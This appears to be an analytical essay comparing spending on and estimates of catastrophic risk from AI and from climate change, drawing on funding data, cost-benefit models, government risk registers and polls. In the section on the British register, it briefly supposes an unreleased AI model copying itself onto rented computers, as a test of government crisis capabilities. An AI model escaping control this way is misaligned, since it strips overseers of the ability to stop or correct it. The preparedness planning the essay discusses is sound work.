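In profiles published in 2022, 80,000 Hours put spending on climate change at over $640 billion a year and spending on catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million. It also thought AI much more likely to cause extinction, so it rated AI higher on both scale and neglectedness. In 2025 it decided to concentrate on AGI. Open Philanthropy, which also judged causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, made AI a priority in 2016 and left most work on emissions to the many funders already in that field.

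The method is weakest on tractability. Early climate subsidies and investment helped make solar electricity about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), but AI safety spending has no comparable record of success. The outcome might depend almost entirely on relations between the United States and China, in which case paying for more safety research would achieve little. Some grants may do harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, hoping to influence its approach to safety, and OpenAI's products later helped start the race between technology companies.

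A cause that is well funded overall can also have neglected parts. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions, while industry received only $29 billion in 2024. A donor interested in clean cement would therefore be entering a field with much less funding than the climate total suggests.

### How much money each cause receives

The broadest climate figure comes from Abraham and colleagues at the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation. They count about $2.0 trillion of climate finance in 2024 and estimate $2.06 trillion for 2025. The count covers new investment in cutting emissions or adapting to warming, including $333 billion that households spent on things like electric cars and heat pumps. It excludes insurance, guarantees and the resale of existing assets. Private sources supplied about three fifths of the total. Only $134 billion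 came as grants, since most of the money was loans or investments that funders expect to earn back. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* asks for closer scrutiny of the scope, method and data before a United Nations committee uses the figure.

Philanthropy is a tiny part of this. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change, about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. Foundations gave $6 billion of that, more than double the 2020 figure, according to Menon and Dooley's *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026).

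The funding platform Manifund keeps a list of 13 AI safety funders. Their donations total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the first figure and about $1 billion of the second. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, but the *AI safety funder bulletin*, another version of the list, notes that Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only its public grants.

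| Total | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Climate finance (Abraham and colleagues) | $2.0 trillion in 2024, about $2.06 trillion in 2025 | Public, corporate and household investment in cutting emissions and adapting |
| Climate philanthropy (ClimateWorks) | $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 | Gifts from foundations and individuals for limiting climate change |
| AI safety funding (Manifund) | About $0.57 billion in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Donations by 13 funders, without AI companies' own safety teams or government institutes |

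Total climate finance is about 1,100 times the donations expected for AI safety in 2026, but climate philanthropy is only 6 to 10 times AI safety philanthropy. The choice between these comparisons can change which cause is the better use of a dollar. The AI sceptic in the worked comparison thought climate change ten times as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. If the two problems are equally tractable, a dollar for AI safety would still do about 110 times as much good as a dollar for climate using the first ratio, but slightly less good using the second.

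Total climate finance is too broad a comparison, because a family buying an electric car does not use up the opportunities open to a charity that campaigns for better methane rules. But counting only philanthropy leaves out governments and companies, which fund some of the projects that a charity might otherwise support. The AI total similarly leaves out AI companies' safety teams, which do much of the research that donors might otherwise pay for.

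These totals don't show donors moving from climate to AI. Menon and Dooley report early signs that climate giving held steady or grew in 2025, while AI safety funding is growing much faster from a far smaller base. Some individual donors may still have switched.

Public money for climate projects in poorer countries fell by 6% in 2024, according to Abraham and colleagues. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record. The United States accounted for 70% of that drop. Donor countries were cutting aid in general, so the drop doesn't show that they chose AI over climate.

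### Bill Gates's climate memo

The best-known recent argument for moving money away from some climate work came from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wanted more spent on health. In *Three tough truths about climate*, published on 28 October and addressed to delegates to that year's United Nations climate conference, Gates (2025) wrote that climate change was a serious problem but would "not lead to humanity's demise". He argued that a doomsday view was directing too much money to short-term emissions targets.

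Gates wanted the conference to judge climate spending by how much it improves lives, especially in the poorest countries, where he considers poverty and disease the larger threats. He cited Climate Impact Lab research that found projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half after accounting for poor countries' expected economic growth. He still wanted emissions to reach zero, mainly through innovation that makes clean products as cheap as dirty ones.

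Bill Gates told journalists that the vaccine fund Gavi can save a life for about $1,000, and that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming to get rid of malaria (Worland 2025, *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo*).

Bressler's work allows a rough check on this. He estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. To save lives as cheaply as Gavi, a climate donation would therefore have to prevent a tonne of emissions for about 23 cents. Cutting emissions directly usually costs far more than that, though a successful campaign for a new law might come close. But Bressler's estimate of deaths is closer to a lower bound, and the calculation includes no benefit except saving lives.

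Gates's figure for vaccines is a better argument than his general rule that the world should deal with climate change, disease and poverty "in proportion to the suffering they cause". Following that rule wouldn't necessarily get the most from each dollar, because a problem can cause enormous suffering that money does little to relieve.

Many scientists objected to the memo, and President Trump welcomed it. Worland agreed with much of it but criticised Gates for ignoring tipping points and the social and political effects of climate damage. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, the geographer Mike Hulme accepted all three "truths" and noted that he had argued much the same in his own book. The climate economist Gernot Wagner, in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, called the memo "less blueprint than Rorschach test", since anyone could quote the parts they liked.

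In the memo, Gates weighs climate spending against vaccines and farming, and he mentions AI as speeding up clean-energy research. The memo doesn't support the view that AI safety deserves the money instead.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Governments often evaluate each project on its own and approve it if the benefits exceed the costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this method can fail when projects are large enough to change how rich a society is.

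In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. Averting one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. They measure welfare as

$$W = -\frac{1}{C_{\text{now}}}-\frac{1}{C_{\text{later}}}$$

so that losing consumption hurts more the less there is of it.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
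| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either disaster, so each project, considered alone, passes the usual cost-benefit test at a cost of 35%. But paying for one leaves society poorer. Averting the other is then worth only 33%, less than its cost, so the best choice is to avert exactly one.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they call very rough. They assume that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, would reduce consumption by 20% on average, and would cost 4% of consumption forever to prevent. The result depends on how strongly society dislikes large losses, measured here by $\eta$, the same quantity as in the discount-rate formula.

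| | $\eta = 2$ | $\eta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most that society would pay to avert a climate catastrophe | 4.8% of consumption | 18% of consumption |
| Dangers worth averting | Mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms | Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods |
| Dangers not worth averting | Climate, earthquakes | Bioterrorism, storms, earthquakes |

With $\eta = 2$, preventing a climate catastrophe passes the test by itself, at 4.8% against a cost of 4%, but is not selected when the other dangers are considered for the same money. The assumptions about the climate are the same in both columns.

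Adding AI to the seven would affect the case for preventing a climate disaster in two opposite ways. The threat of an AI disaster makes the future poorer on average, which raises the value of preventing a climate disaster. But paying to prevent the AI disaster would leave less money for the climate. This second effect is negligible at present, because donations to AI safety are less than 0.01% of the world's output. It would become significant if governments spent as much on AI safety as some economists recommend.

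### How much to spend on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones starts from the value that American government agencies place on a life, about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, then works out the best amount to spend each year until the danger arrives. If annual spending is $x$, the risk is

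$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi e^{-ax}\right]$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $a$ measures how effective the money is. With his baseline inputs, the answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Changed to | Best annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
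| Risk of extinction from AI | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Even 1% of American GDP would be about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

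In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending is justified only if the risk is above about 0.24% over the decade. Spread evenly over time, Ord's 1 in 10 for AI comes to about 1% a decade, which is Jones's baseline. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% by 2100, or about 0.4% a decade, which would justify spending about 5.5% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, which would not justify any spending. Ord's figure for climate change, at 0.01% a decade, would not either, so on these inputs climate spending would have to be justified entirely by lesser harms.

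Nobody has measured how effective the money would be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one way to reduce the risk: moving computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research, mostly early in a period of very fast progress. In this model, customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have had during that period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Gan describes these figures as a conditional scenario, and they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they can't confirm Jones's guess about effectiveness.

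### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the American government's existing methods to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The calculation by Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, runs as follows:

1. Estimates from Ord of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war combine to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.
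2. A set of precautions costing less than $400 billion would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the precautions would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

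The benefit exceeds the cost even though every figure in the last step is cautious. With what they consider more reasonable inputs, including a 0.5-point fall in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. They didn't include climate change, so the result can't be used to rank it against AI.

The result is also less informative about AI than it seems. More than 90% of the itemised cost is for preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion. That spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is a modest requirement, but the calculation doesn't show that the spending would meet it. Ord's 10% for AI also overestimates the chance of five billion deaths, because it includes futures in which humanity loses control and nobody dies.

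Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of American GDP for ten years costs about $2.9 trillion and lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's estimates, their precautions are about 20 times as effective per dollar.

### The value of future people

Critics object that the case for spending on existential risk depends on caring about people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley partly agree. They argue that if the non-existence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose almost any sacrifice on people alive today, perhaps cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges. Voters would reject that, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they argue would reduce existential risk by almost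 as much. About 80% of the life-years saved in their calculation belong to Americans already alive, and Jones reached the 15.8% figure without counting any future people.

This reply preserves the case for spending on AI safety but weakens the case for ranking it far above climate change. In the worked comparison, AI was about 300 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe but only four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who counts only people alive now should care more about the fourfold difference.

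The discount rate has the opposite effect. At 7% a year, a death ten years from now counts about half as much as one today, and a death a century from now about a thousandth as much. An official who used that rate, instead of Stern's 0.1%, would give almost no weight to the worst of climate change.

Growiec and Prettner weigh the danger of extinction against the wealth that very advanced AI might create. They find that society should spend a great deal to reduce the danger, and might do better not to build the technology if some danger remains. The second finding reverses if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, because enough wealth could then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, they find that large spending on safety is justified.

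### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the future could hold ten million billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average. By that arithmetic, a far-fetched project with an unprovable effect could be a better use of money than any hospital. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and it resembles the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

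Defenders of AI safety reply that a risk of 1% or 10% isn't tiny. That is true, but at Shulman and Thornley's rate, a donation of $10 million would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 40 million. The defenders can compare donating to voting, where one ballot almost never decides an election but millions together do. The comparison works only if AI safety spending as a whole makes a real difference, which is again a question of tractability.

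Counting only people alive today limits the problem, because with eight billion people a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk saves eight lives on average. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level, but that rule needs a principled way of grouping scenarios, because almost any danger can look negligible if it is divided into enough of them.

This objection applies more strongly to the existential risk from climate change than to the risk from AI, particularly if Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right. But the case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on the existential risk from climate change.

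### Who gains from the numbers

Funders and companies may also favour figures that suit them. Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the donations on Manifund's list for 2026, so many researchers depend on an organisation that already considers AI very dangerous. An AI company can call its products dangerous to make them sound powerful, or call them safe to try to avoid regulation. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, expects to donate $250 million to AI safety in 2026.

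The climate debate involves similar conflicts of interest. Oil companies benefited for decades from doubts about warming, and clean-technology companies benefit from alarm about it. Gates's investment firm has backed more than 150 clean-energy companies. When the dean of Columbia University's climate school commented on Gates's memo in *Fortune*, the magazine disclosed that Gates was a major donor to the school (Abramson (2025)).

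A financial interest is a reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong. Open Philanthropy paid for Carlsmith's report, but it also helped fund the tournament, whose superforecasters saw much less danger. Jones publishes the inputs, as do Shulman and Thornley, so a reader who suspects bias can change the numbers and recalculate. It is harder to correct for a missing question, and the tournament didn't ask about extinction from climate change.

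## Government risk assessments and the public debate

Governments have to prepare for AI and climate disasters even if people disagree about how likely they are. Several official assessments cover both, but most do not estimate the probability of either catastrophe.

### The American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to civilisation over the next 30 years. The two agencies gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government. RAND's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

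The Act defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). This definition is narrower than Ord's. An AI takeover that didn't kill everyone would count at most as a global catastrophe, which the Act defines as serious harm to civilisation worldwide.

RAND's findings on the two risks are very different in kind:

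| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous; could destabilise societies or disempower humanity | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems, followed by slower economic growth |
| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | 2°C of warming is likely, but catastrophic only locally or regionally; more than 4°C has a chance below 1% and could be catastrophic |
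| Evidence | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Good temperature predictions for the near term, with more doubt about later decades and tipping points |

The 1% is the chance of reaching a given temperature, so the chance of a catastrophe would be lower. RAND's summary gives no date by which that temperature would be reached, and the 1% is below the 2% to 10% that seems reasonable for this century.

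The figure for supervolcanoes also covers only the chance of an eruption, not the harm it would do. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year, or 0.67% over a century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supereruption at 1 in 10,000 over the same period, which implies that about one supereruption in 67 would permanently ruin humanity's future. Geologists can use the geological record to estimate how often volcanoes erupt, but they have no comparable record of civilisations recovering afterwards.

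Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. The first is that the evidence is too thin for many of the hazards. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists don't understand extreme climate change well enough. Even carefully eliciting expert opinion would probably be inadequate, so Willis and colleagues would have little confidence in a probability from any source.

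Their second reason is that the hazards come from very different processes and the evidence about each is different. They think comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they ask the same questions about each hazard: how it works, what it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. The answers show which steps towards a disaster people understand and where someone could interrupt the sequence.

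This is a good way to plan for a single hazard, but it doesn't help much with dividing a budget between hazards. An official who has read all six chapters still has to decide whether another million dollars should go to AI or to climate, and the assessment provides no common measure for comparing the two.

Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation. As in the IPCC's ratings, low confidence doesn't mean that they think either outcome is unlikely.

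They also list ways to prevent each hazard, interrupt it, reduce its effects and recover from it. For AI, the prevention options include pausing development until there are safety protocols. Every other hazard has at least one entry under response and recovery, but the AI entry is "not applicable" because the possible routes and outcomes are so uncertain.

### The British register

The British government quantifies far more dangers than RAND does, but it excludes both AI and climate change from the main scale. On 14 July it published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a confidential assessment. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

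For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible after they remove highly unlikely extremes. They then rate its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on seven kinds of harm, and place its likelihood in one of five bands:

| Likelihood score | Chance of happening |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
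| 5 | Above 25% |

The likelihood scores cover the next five years, or the next two for malicious threats, because attackers' methods change quickly. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

The UK government calls these acute risks, meaning events that start at a definite time and need an emergency response. It treats AI and climate change as chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. A separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, covers 26 chronic risks without scoring them. The government says their "systemic and enduring nature" makes the usual assessment of probability and impact less effective.

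Estimating the chance that something will happen within five years makes sense for a flood but not for climate change, which is already happening. Asking how bad climate change will be is more useful than asking whether it will occur. The assessment therefore uses workshops and imagined futures to explore how each chronic risk might develop and how it could make acute risks worse. For example, warming makes heatwaves and floods more likely, and AI could help criminals carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons.

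The drawback is that a sudden AI disaster gets no score. The AI entry in the chronic analysis covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, weapons and an arms race between countries, but not the possibility that people lose control of AI. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), the responsible minister, answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that all risks were under review and that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition still calls AI a chronic risk, and the new risks it describes do not include loss of control.

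Some of the estimates from earlier sections can be converted to the register's scale. The table assumes a constant hazard rate.

| Estimate | Within two years | Within five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from climate change (Ord) | 0.002% | 0.005% | 1 |
| Extinction from AI (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI (Ord) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2 |
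| Extinction from AI (Hubinger) | 2.1% | 5.1% | 3 or 4 |
| Destruction or disempowerment by AI without a slowdown (Jurkovic) | 29% | 57% | 5 |

AI could therefore receive any score from 1 to 5, depending on whose estimate the officials believed. If they used Hubinger's estimate and the five-year window, extinction from AI would get the same likelihood score as a pandemic. With the two-year window, it would score one point lower. It isn't obvious which window should apply, because an AI might escape human control without anyone acting maliciously, but the danger could change as quickly as any cyber threat.

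Existential climate risk scores 1, the lowest band, over either time window. That band covers every probability below 0.2%, so the score would still be 1 if Ord's estimate were 30 times too low. A five-year window is also a poor way to assess a danger that grows over the century.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the register's design leaves out the most serious AI scenarios. The paper reports that the confidential assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Ord's estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000 per century, averages 1 in 100,000 a year, which is exactly the cutoff. His AI estimate is about 100 times higher, so low probability alone would be a weak reason for leaving AI out.

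A government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for it poorly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials had not prepared for a pandemic disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19.

Their alternative is to start with what a government must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without estimating a probability. The same exercise would let RAND fill in the AI entry it marked "not applicable".

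Mengesha and colleagues propose a systematic way to assess which government capabilities matter in AI disasters. They divide these disasters into four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and split each class into eight kinds of scenario using three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended. They then rate how useful and necessary each capability would be in each scenario. In their pilot, the abilities to coordinate government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities.

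The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the ranking is very tentative. The method also can't avoid probabilities altogether. Giving every scenario equal weight is a judgement about which ones matter, and a government that can't afford to prepare for all of them will have to decide which are too unlikely. But the method does identify cheap preparations that would help in many disasters, which is useful whether someone thinks the risk is 1% or 50%.

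### The World Economic Forum's ranking

Journalists often cite the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* as a ranking of the world's dangers. The Forum publishes a new edition each January, and for this one it surveyed about 1,300 people in August and September 2025. About 38% worked in business and 24% in universities, with most of the rest in government, charities and international organisations.

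The Forum asked respondents to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7, and ranked the risks by their average scores. In a separate question, it asked them to choose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026".

| Risk | Chose it as the likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank over two years | Severity rank over ten years |
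|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 8% | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 24th | 3rd |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% | 30th | 5th |

Climate change and AI both look much worse over the longer period, and AI rises more places between the two lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. Respondents answered a year before the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of autumn 2026, so the next edition's results may well differ.

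The ranks don't establish that extreme weather is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, because nobody estimated a probability. They don't establish that it would do more damage either. A respondent who thinks AI will probably do modest harm but has a 5% chance of killing everyone can't express both beliefs in a single score from 1 to 7. Two people with this view might give AI a 2 and a 7, depending on whether they scored the likely outcome or the extreme one.

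The list also splits each subject into several risks. Climate change contributes to the entries for extreme weather, critical change to Earth systems, and shortages of food and water, while AI contributes to those for disinformation and cyberattacks. Merging or dividing these categories could change the ranking even if nobody's opinion changed. The survey is still useful as a measure of how a large group of influential people say they feel about these dangers. It found, for instance, that their two-year severity scores for every environmental risk had fallen since the previous year.

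### The scientific panels

The climate entries in these assessments draw on the work of the IPCC, which governments set up in 1988. AI has two much younger counterparts. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a British summit in 2023 and published its first full edition in January 2025. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

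| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | About 100 experts | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors and approve the summaries line by line | Nominate advisers; the writers decide the content | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Main reports | Every five to seven years | Yearly | Yearly |

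Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC slow, but governments find it hard to dispute a sentence they have already approved. Bengio's group gave up that advantage to publish faster. Even a yearly report was too slow for AI, so the group published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

Bengio's group has given no probability that AI will destroy civilisation, and the IPCC has given none for climate change. The first AI report said that experts disagreed about loss of control, with some considering it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This describes the dispute accurately, but a probability would be more useful to planners if anyone could justify one.

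Another advantage of the IPCC, which a new panel can't easily copy, is that climate scientists can express much of what they know in degrees of warming. Governments can set targets in the same unit, as they did when they agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. AI has no equivalent unit. Test scores measure what systems can do and computing power measures what it took to build them, but a small rise in either might change the danger a lot or not at all.

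On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, four years after founding the IPCC, and that treaty set no binding limits on emissions. If they met Guterres's deadline, they would have a framework a little over two years after creating the AI panel.

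A framework would probably need to say when countries must act. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over such thresholds can block cooperation, as they have in climate negotiations. Countries may disagree about where to set a threshold or, once they have agreed on one, about whether somebody has crossed it. The second kind of dispute could be worse for AI than for climate change, because temperatures are much easier to check than a company's unreleased model.

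### The 2023 statement and the choice of comparison

The best-known public comparison of AI with other dangers is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Nam quotes it in full in *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

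The sentence doesn't mention climate change, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the signatories consider it less dangerous. The words "such as" introduce examples, and Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, was among the signatories. Ord's probabilities don't explain the choice of examples, since he gave nuclear war and climate change the same 1 in 1,000. Pandemics and nuclear war resemble the AI disasters that worry the signatories because either could kill a vast number of people very quickly.

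Others prefer the comparison with climate change because they expect AI to do its damage slowly. Benjamin Boudreaux, who also worked on the RAND assessment, worries more about small harms building up than about one sudden event. "Like climate change, AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe", he says in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). On this view, the British government's "chronic" label fits AI quite well, though it is a poor fit for the scenario at the centre of Ord's book.

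By autumn 2026, after public warnings from Jacob Coxon and other AI researchers, writers were directly comparing the dangers of AI and climate change. The summary of The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) calls both frightening and caused by humans, and adds that one "has raced to the forefront of the global conversation". However, AI's recent lead in public attention is not evidence that it is the greater danger.

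Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, ranks AI as the higher priority, though he says that both deserve serious attention. He thinks the main difference between them is timing, and that people waste effort arguing about which disaster would be bigger. AI is developing faster than laws can follow, and decisions in the next few years could affect how people handle everything else, including the climate. He also says that people lack the will to stop climate change, which pressure can alter, whereas with AI they lack the knowledge, which pressure can't supply.

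His point about timing is a reasonable argument for acting on AI soon, and it doesn't depend on a precise p(doom). The contrast between will and knowledge is less convincing. Nobody knows how to make very advanced AI reliably safe, but governments could slow its development by restricting the chips and data centres it needs. Doing so is largely a matter of will, so public pressure could work there too.

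Hattiangadi and colleagues, by contrast, rank climate catastrophe as the greater risk. They describe the supposedly tiny chance of an AI apocalypse as the good news and climate change as the bad news. They write that even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade.

### Do AI fears distract from other problems?

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that extinction talk suits the AI companies. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because people across American politics were starting to oppose data centres and the use of AI in classrooms. Whatever the executives really believe, she calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the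 already known harms". She adds that the people who profit from AI are likely to also profit from spending on AI safety.

This is a reason to distrust executives who choose which dangers to discuss, but a weaker reason to distrust Coxon, who resigned, or academics with no stake in the companies. The claim that the warnings distract people is separate, and researchers can test it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people were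 much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which fear of one danger reduces fear of another. But reading a few headlines in an experiment is very different from following months of news coverage. Lennard is also concerned with more than public worry. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so discussion of extinction could displace other subjects even if nobody became less concerned about them. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test this, or whether AI warnings reduce concern about the climate.

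Psychologists had long suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. When Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and during the Covid-19 pandemic, they found little sign of this in views on climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues later found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but didn't worry about it less. If AI has a similar effect, people may remain concerned about the climate while hearing and talking about it less.

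Some politicians act on both kinds of harm rather than treating them as competing concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders called in 2025 for a halt to new data centres, which also concern Lennard, and has since introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Anyone who wants to slow data centre construction, whether for the sake of the climate, electricity bills or human survival, could support both measures.

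### What polls ask

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various possible causes of "the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause it, and somewhat more were concerned about climate change. The poll is useful for this comparison because it asked the same people the same question about both dangers, and its wording matches the outcome well. However, the question has no deadline and measures concern instead of probability.

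The World Economic Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose, from a list of 34 risks, the five that they thought would most threaten their own country by 2027. An economic downturn came first in both Belgium and Austria. In Belgium the harmful effects of AI came fifth and no environmental risk made the top five, while in Austria extreme weather came second and AI didn't make the top five. The question was about ordinary national problems up to 2027, so a respondent who believed that AI might kill everyone in 2035 would have no reason to choose it.

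Newer polls tend to cover AI alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. "Harm people" could mean anything from a fatal accident to extinction, so the result can't be compared with a poll about whether AI or climate change will end humanity.
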